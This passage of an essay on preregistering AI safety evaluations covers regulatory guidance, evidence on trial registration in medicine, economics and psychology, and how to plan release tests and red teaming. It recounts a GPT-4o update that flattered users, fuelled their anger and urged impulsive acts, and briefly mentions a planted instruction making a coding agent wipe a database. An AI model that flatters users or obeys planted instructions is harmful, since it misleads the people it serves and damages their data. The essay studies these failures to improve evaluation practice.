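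The audit is itself preregistered, so a reader can check it the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor report that one of their three confirmatory hypotheses failed, a result that authors without a plan can leave out. They registered the study before they posted the paper. A careful reader would also check whether they registered it before running the search, because the articles were already in the database and anyone could have looked at them first. The introduction names a combined failure rate as the main descriptive result, but the abstract does not give it. The omission may simply be due to limited space, but a reader using COMPare's method would flag it for a closer look.

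### What official guidance asks for

Several public bodies now tell evaluators what to settle or disclose. The most detailed recent advice is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, whose companion, AI 800-3, deals with statistical models. The European Union also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and California has a law on frontier AI, SB 53.

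| Guidance | What the developer or evaluator should fix or disclose | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | The objective and choice of benchmark, then how the test runs and how the results are analysed and reported | No. NIST released it in January 2026 as a voluntary draft, and comments closed on 31 March |
| International Network | The purpose, a working definition of what the test measures, and the procedure; then every setting tried and discarded | No |
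| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers, evaluations that are valid and reproducible, and a dated log of changes to the safety framework | Developers choose whether to sign, but the duties in the EU's AI Act behind it are law |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification | Yes, for large frontier developers |
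| Evaluation Cards | The settings, source and documentation behind each published score | No |

The Network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. It defines this as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluator sets up the model to be tested. But the recommendation appears only in the glossary, and the definition does not mention a public registry or a date that outsiders can check, so an evaluator could follow it with a private document. *PREP-Eval v1.0* provides a fuller procedure.

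The Network advises evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best from a model to do so on separate items from those that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, which the evaluator should not look at until the tuning is over. This protects against tuning to the final test items even when nobody has registered a plan. It would not stop an evaluator from choosing a different metric after seeing the final scores.

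The Network also excludes much of safety testing from the document: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results. Little of the document addresses the coding-agent company's case, although the company could still use the advice on logs and data.

The EU code goes furthest in requiring evaluations to be sound. Developers who sign it must show that a result reflects what they meant to test (internal validity), that it holds outside the test (external validity) and that others can reproduce it. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. Signatories send their full framework and reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. SB 53 is more useful to outside readers because a developer that moves a threshold has to publish its reasons, though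 it doesn't have to say which results it had already seen.

*Evaluation Cards* shows that current reporting is far from this. The project gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same combination, the outside group gave these settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

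The cards do not solve the problem of missing plans. Software fills in the cards from documents that developers have already published, which saves effort but limits the cards to what someone chose to disclose. The project relies on preregistration systems to record commitments made before a run, and links to them, so a reader who finds no link still has to use the label "no plan found".

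## What a fixed plan achieves and what it costs

Most AI safety claims have no dated plan behind them. AI evaluators have registered too few studies to show how much a plan would improve those claims, so the best evidence comes from medicine, economics and psychology.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Before publication, the investigators had registered all 25 trials that appeared from 2000 on, which meant declaring a primary outcome in advance, but none of the 30 that appeared earlier. The treatment improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but in only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

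Registration would explain the drop if earlier investigators had measured many things and presented whichever came out best as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in 48% to 56% of the later trials, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are among the 12.

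However, every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around that time could also be the cause. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities:

- **Tougher comparisons.** Later trials might have tested drugs against effective rivals, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after).
- **Weaker drugs.** Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that this matters, because nearly all the treatments in both periods had already done well in earlier studies.
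- **Better routine care.** If patients in the control group also do well, a new treatment has less to add. They could not rule this out.
- **More NHLBI involvement.** The institute helped to run nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones.

The drop remains among the trials on their list that counted deaths or events such as strokes. Roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones. The other trials had an intermediate primary outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve. About half of the earlier trials were of this kind, compared with only 4 of the later 25, so the change in outcomes could explain part of the overall drop.

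Five earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from any cause, and at most one later trial did. The numbers are too small to be sure that this change is real, but if it is, registration is unlikely to explain it, because deaths from any cause are hard to redefine after the fact. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

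Comparing trials of the same treatment avoids some of these problems. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) did this in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, using 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, each of which pools the trials on one question. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81. If the trials registered on time found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the others would typically find a cut of about 35%. The 95% interval, 0.65 to 1.02, just includes no difference. The unregistered trials were also much smaller, with a median of 87 patients against 242, and small trials often report larger effects regardless of registration.

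The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, the primary outcome was statistically significant in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones.

### A registration number or a detailed plan

Economists can register a trial without attaching an analysis plan, and about half do. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could therefore study registration and analysis plans separately, using 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. For 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered before the trial ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

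One method compares the number of results just above the threshold for significance with the number just below it. Without selection, the two numbers should be similar. A surplus just above the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals rejected results that fell just short.

Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of borderline results that fell on the significant side of the 5% threshold was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result made publication 2.09 times as likely for registered trials without a plan, compared with 1.38 times for those with one.

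However, the difference did not appear at the 10% threshold, and trials with a plan did not do significantly better than trials that nobody had registered, so the researchers who registered without a plan may simply have been an unusual group. Brodeur and colleagues added this analysis after writing their own plan and label it exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers who write a plan voluntarily may already be more careful.

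A bare registration would do little to constrain what researchers report. About a third of the results in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some researchers registered an outcome as vague as "health outcomes", which nearly any result would fit. An AI developer who registers an intention to "test the model for harmful behaviour" has committed to equally little.

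Researchers also have to follow a detailed plan or report their changes to it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at psychology studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. They found 38 plans but excluded 11 because they couldn't tell which version was final or because basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed the plan completely and 1 disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one change that the researchers had not fully disclosed. Thirteen had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 to the rules for excluding data.

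Many of these changes were small and made for good reasons. Researchers in one study mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80, and reported it. But researchers may fear that admitting a change will make their study look worse. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, about 17% of those who had preregistered a study said they had run into this problem. Readers who count every disclosed deviation against a study give researchers a reason to hide deviations.

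*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) later found the same weaknesses in a larger sample of 300 studies. Plans often lacked detail, and undisclosed deviations were frequent. Plans based on more comprehensive templates were typically easier for others to carry out.

The evidence on results is mixed, which is unsurprising when plans are this loose. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, by contrast, preregistered studies had clearly smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.16. The matched comparison is the fairer test because researchers who preregister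 may also choose different questions.

Sports science falls in between. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that the results of preregistered studies fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of cases, partly supported it in 26% and did not support it in 28%. For other studies, the figures were 57%, 28% and 15%. But in 93 of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, the hypothesis was missing from the registration or differed from the one registered.

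Psychology journals have a stronger format, the registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that this format increases the number of published results that do not support the hypothesis. The format would suit an outside AI evaluator who has a contract to publish. Someone other than the developer would check the plan for vague wording, and disappointing results would still be published.

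### The update that passed its tests

A tester can faithfully follow a detailed plan that doesn't test for the failure that occurs. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

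OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new model before release. Automated evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of real users tried the model, and OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Experts also spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks".

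The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to training that focused too much on short-term user feedback. It does not mention the expert testers' doubts or the decision to release despite them. Someone who read only that account would conclude that nobody had noticed a problem. The later account also gives a more complicated cause. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down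 ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

If OpenAI had registered those same tests in advance, with a rule to release the update if the automated scores held up and users preferred it, it would have released the same model. The rule would also have made the testers' doubts easier to dismiss, since nobody had registered "feels off" as an outcome. The problem was the choice of surrogate, because whether people like a reply when they read it is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Flattery makes people like a reply more but makes the reply worse for them. Adding more users to the trial would have measured their preferences more precisely without fixing this problem.

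Still, a better plan could have caught this failure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A team that starts from its existing tests will not see that one is missing, but listing each behaviour in the Model Spec with its release test would have shown that sycophancy had none.

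It is harder to decide how much weight the testers' unease should have had. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel that something is off with an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, a company that stops for every doubt will rarely release anything. A plan can give the testers a defined role without settling that question:

- Testers write down their verdict before they see the scores or the users' ratings.
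- A serious doubt leads to a new test aimed at that doubt, on conversations that nobody has used yet.
- Testers can delay a release but cannot approve one that has failed its other tests.
- The company keeps a record of every doubt and what came of it, so that after a year it knows how often its testers are right.

OpenAI similarly committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when users' ratings look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

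### Looking for failures that are on no list

Sycophancy was a known kind of failure before April 2025, but finding failures that nobody has thought of requires looking without knowing what to look for. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of weaknesses a system has, and only later used it to produce success rates. If a tester finds one planted instruction that makes the coding agent wipe a database, the company can fix the weakness without knowing how common it is.

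A plan that listed every attack in advance would hinder the testers, because good attackers build on attempts that partly work. The company can instead fix which systems the testers may attack, how many hours they have and what counts as harm, and require them to report every success. Knowing the hours helps readers decide how much weight to give a search that found nothing. This kind of search doesn't measure a failure rate, and the company shouldn't present its results as one.

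Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, have argued over how far planning should go. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue for planning in *Preregistering NLP research*. They want researchers to state their hypotheses, data and analysis before they begin, and would like journals to offer registered reports. They also suggest questions to answer before reading a system's mistakes, such as what errors the researcher expects, how to sample the outputs and how many people will judge them. A researcher who has written down what to expect can tell which findings are surprising.

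They acknowledge the main objection by quoting the statisticians Gelman and Loken on their own applied work: "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." They propose treating such discoveries as exploratory and, where possible, checking them on a new test set.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, reply with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who defends preregistration, and Socart, who attacks it. Several of their exchanges also apply to AI safety.

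Socart's example of an unforeseeable finding comes from a study of a language model trained on many languages. The researchers found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those with a different script, and that this transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have known beforehand which similarities would matter. Zeny answers that they could have registered the range of things they would examine, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing.

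Socart also worries that if preregistered papers seem more trustworthy and get accepted more often, supervisors will steer their students towards questions with predictable answers. Zeny would welcome a shift towards confirmatory work. Vaccaro is more conciliatory in answering a similar objection, saying that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploratory, and that a surprising result is more convincing if it holds up in a registered follow-up than if the researcher claims to have predicted it. This answer permits exploratory work but doesn't ensure that it will earn researchers publications or promotions. The concern is serious for safety work, where an unexpected failure can matter more than many confirmed predictions.

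Another exchange concerns looking at the data before registering a hypothesis. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. After a first look at the soldiers, Hippocrates registers only the hypothesis about the brain. He appears to have made a successful prediction, and the failed one goes unreported. Zeny would have him register before collecting any data. Socart objects that this allows only one registered study per dataset, while most NLP papers reuse existing data. The objection applies less to an AI developer with customers, because it gets new sessions every day.

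Both sides accept that researchers should be able to reclassify a study as exploratory. Socart describes Ann and Bob, who both expect a certain training technique to beat its competitors but find that a different one does better. Ann changes her hypothesis and publishes what she found. Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his favourite wins. Ann's paper is misleading if she claims to have predicted the result, but the result is real. A rule that treats every departure from the plan as a failure would encourage researchers to do what Bob did. If Ann can call her work exploratory without being punished, she has no reason to claim that she predicted the result.

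### Time and money

The laboratory trial of AI help for beginners cost $1.9 million, according to METR. It took a team of four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. AI companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, so they cannot use a trial like this to decide whether to release the model being tested.

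The participants' eight weeks in the laboratory were only a small part of that time. The team also had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit people, all of which it would have had to do without registering a plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues find that preregistration adds little work, because an ethics board often requires a similar description anyway. But Brodeur and colleagues note that a thorough plan takes a long time to write for trials with many outcomes, and that this is probably hardest for researchers with little time or assistance. The coding-agent company would have to make nearly all the decisions in its one-page plan at some point, but writing the plan forces it to make them sooner, when it knows less.

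The trial was not expensive compared with the alternatives. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million (VCT) and $2.9 million (LAB-Bench). Unlike a trial, a benchmark can be rerun on every new model, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks within months. After that, the benchmark no longer helps to rule out danger. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

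A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would need about 700 people. At the same average cost of $12,400 per person, that comes to $8.7 million, though the real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still reflect what people can do in a laboratory. This schedule makes sense only if the company can undo a release. If a trial reveals a danger, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back, so it should have the trial results before it publishes.

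METR also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining and use whichever models are current. Each new group using AI would need its own comparison group from the same months, because the internet and the available tutorials also change.

### Fixing some things and leaving others open

An evaluator can fix some parts of an evaluation in advance and leave others open. How much to fix should depend on what the evaluation is for.

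| Kind of evaluation | What to fix | What to leave open | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for new failures | Scope, hours, definition of harm | The attacks | Explore on one sample, confirm on another |
| Investigation of an incident | Purpose, which records to read | The explanation | A plan with dated amendments |
| Trial with people | Primary outcome, rules for any change | Numbers and difficulty in later stages | Adaptive design |
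| Research claim that could depend on the prompt or judge | The full set of variants, how to combine them | Nothing within that set | Report all reasonable analyses |
| Check before each release | Estimand, margin, decision rule | Sessions, drawn after the candidate is final | Standing plan |

**Exploring on one sample and confirming on another** costs less than it seems. Suppose the coding-agent company wants to know whether the new version is worse in any of 20 kinds of session. It can test all 20 on all its data with a Bonferroni correction. Or it can use half the data to pick the most suspicious kind and the other half to test only that one. Measured in standard errors of the full data, the true difference needed for an 80% chance of detection is:

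- all 20 kinds, with the correction: 3.02 + 0.84 = 3.9
- one kind, on half the data: √2 × (1.96 + 0.84) = 4.0

The two methods are about equally sensitive. With 50 kinds, the correction requires 4.1, while the split still requires 4.0, provided the first half identified the right kind. Exploring the first half may also reveal a failure nobody had listed, which a correction cannot do. If the company can draw new sessions for the second test, it does not have to divide its data.

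**Dated amendments** suit work in which the question develops. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a proposal for qualitative researchers to keep updating their plans. An engineer reading an agent's records to find out why it deleted a customer's files can't state the answer beforehand, but can note each suspicion and the date it arose. Readers should know if the final explanation came only after three others failed. The psychology studies show that such a record is useful only if the researchers also report the changes in the published paper.

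**Adaptive designs** allow changes that follow rules set in advance, like the staged designs in Vaccaro's template. The laboratory trial might have benefited from such a rule if it could have been run in stages. Under the team's planning assumptions, about 12 of the first 40 participants would have completed the core tasks. At the rate the team observed, about two would have. The team could have counted successes without knowing who had used AI, so a rule such as "if fewer than five succeed, recruit more people" would not have let anyone favour one group. But each additional stage would have taken another eight weeks, and the models would have changed in the meantime.

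**Reporting all reasonable analyses** helps when no single choice is clearly right. Vaccaro suggests registering every variant and fixing a rule for summarising the results, such as a pooled estimate or the worst case. The coding-agent company might have three acceptable judges, two defensible ways of counting timeouts and two sets of weights, which makes 12 analyses. It could require the new version to stay within the margin in all 12, but such a strict rule will produce more inconclusive results. An average over the 12 would be more lenient, but it depends on which analyses the company included, since three near-identical judges that favour the new version would outweigh one that does not.

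A standing plan takes the least work for a company with frequent releases. The company writes the plan once and adds only the version and date for each new candidate. The plan always predates the candidate, and the results remain comparable over time.

Small declines can accumulate over repeated evaluations, though. The coding-agent company accepts a new version if its failure rate is less than 0.1 percentage points worse than the last version's. If it releases 12 versions in a year, each 0.08 points worse than the one before, the failure rate rises from 0.22% to 1.18%, even though every version was within the margin. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the version its customers were using at the start of the year. Repetition also makes it more likely that the company will wrongly accept a version. A version exactly at the margin has a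 2.5% chance of passing, so with 12 such versions the chance that at least one passes is 26%.

A standing plan also goes out of date. Its tests can become too easy for newer models, as happened at Anthropic, and customers find new uses for the product. The company can revise the plan on fixed dates, before the next candidate exists, and specify in advance what will replace a test that becomes too easy. It should keep some time free for people to test without a script. When they find a new kind of failure, the company can write a test for it, run that test on the current version to get a baseline, and add it to the plan for the next release.
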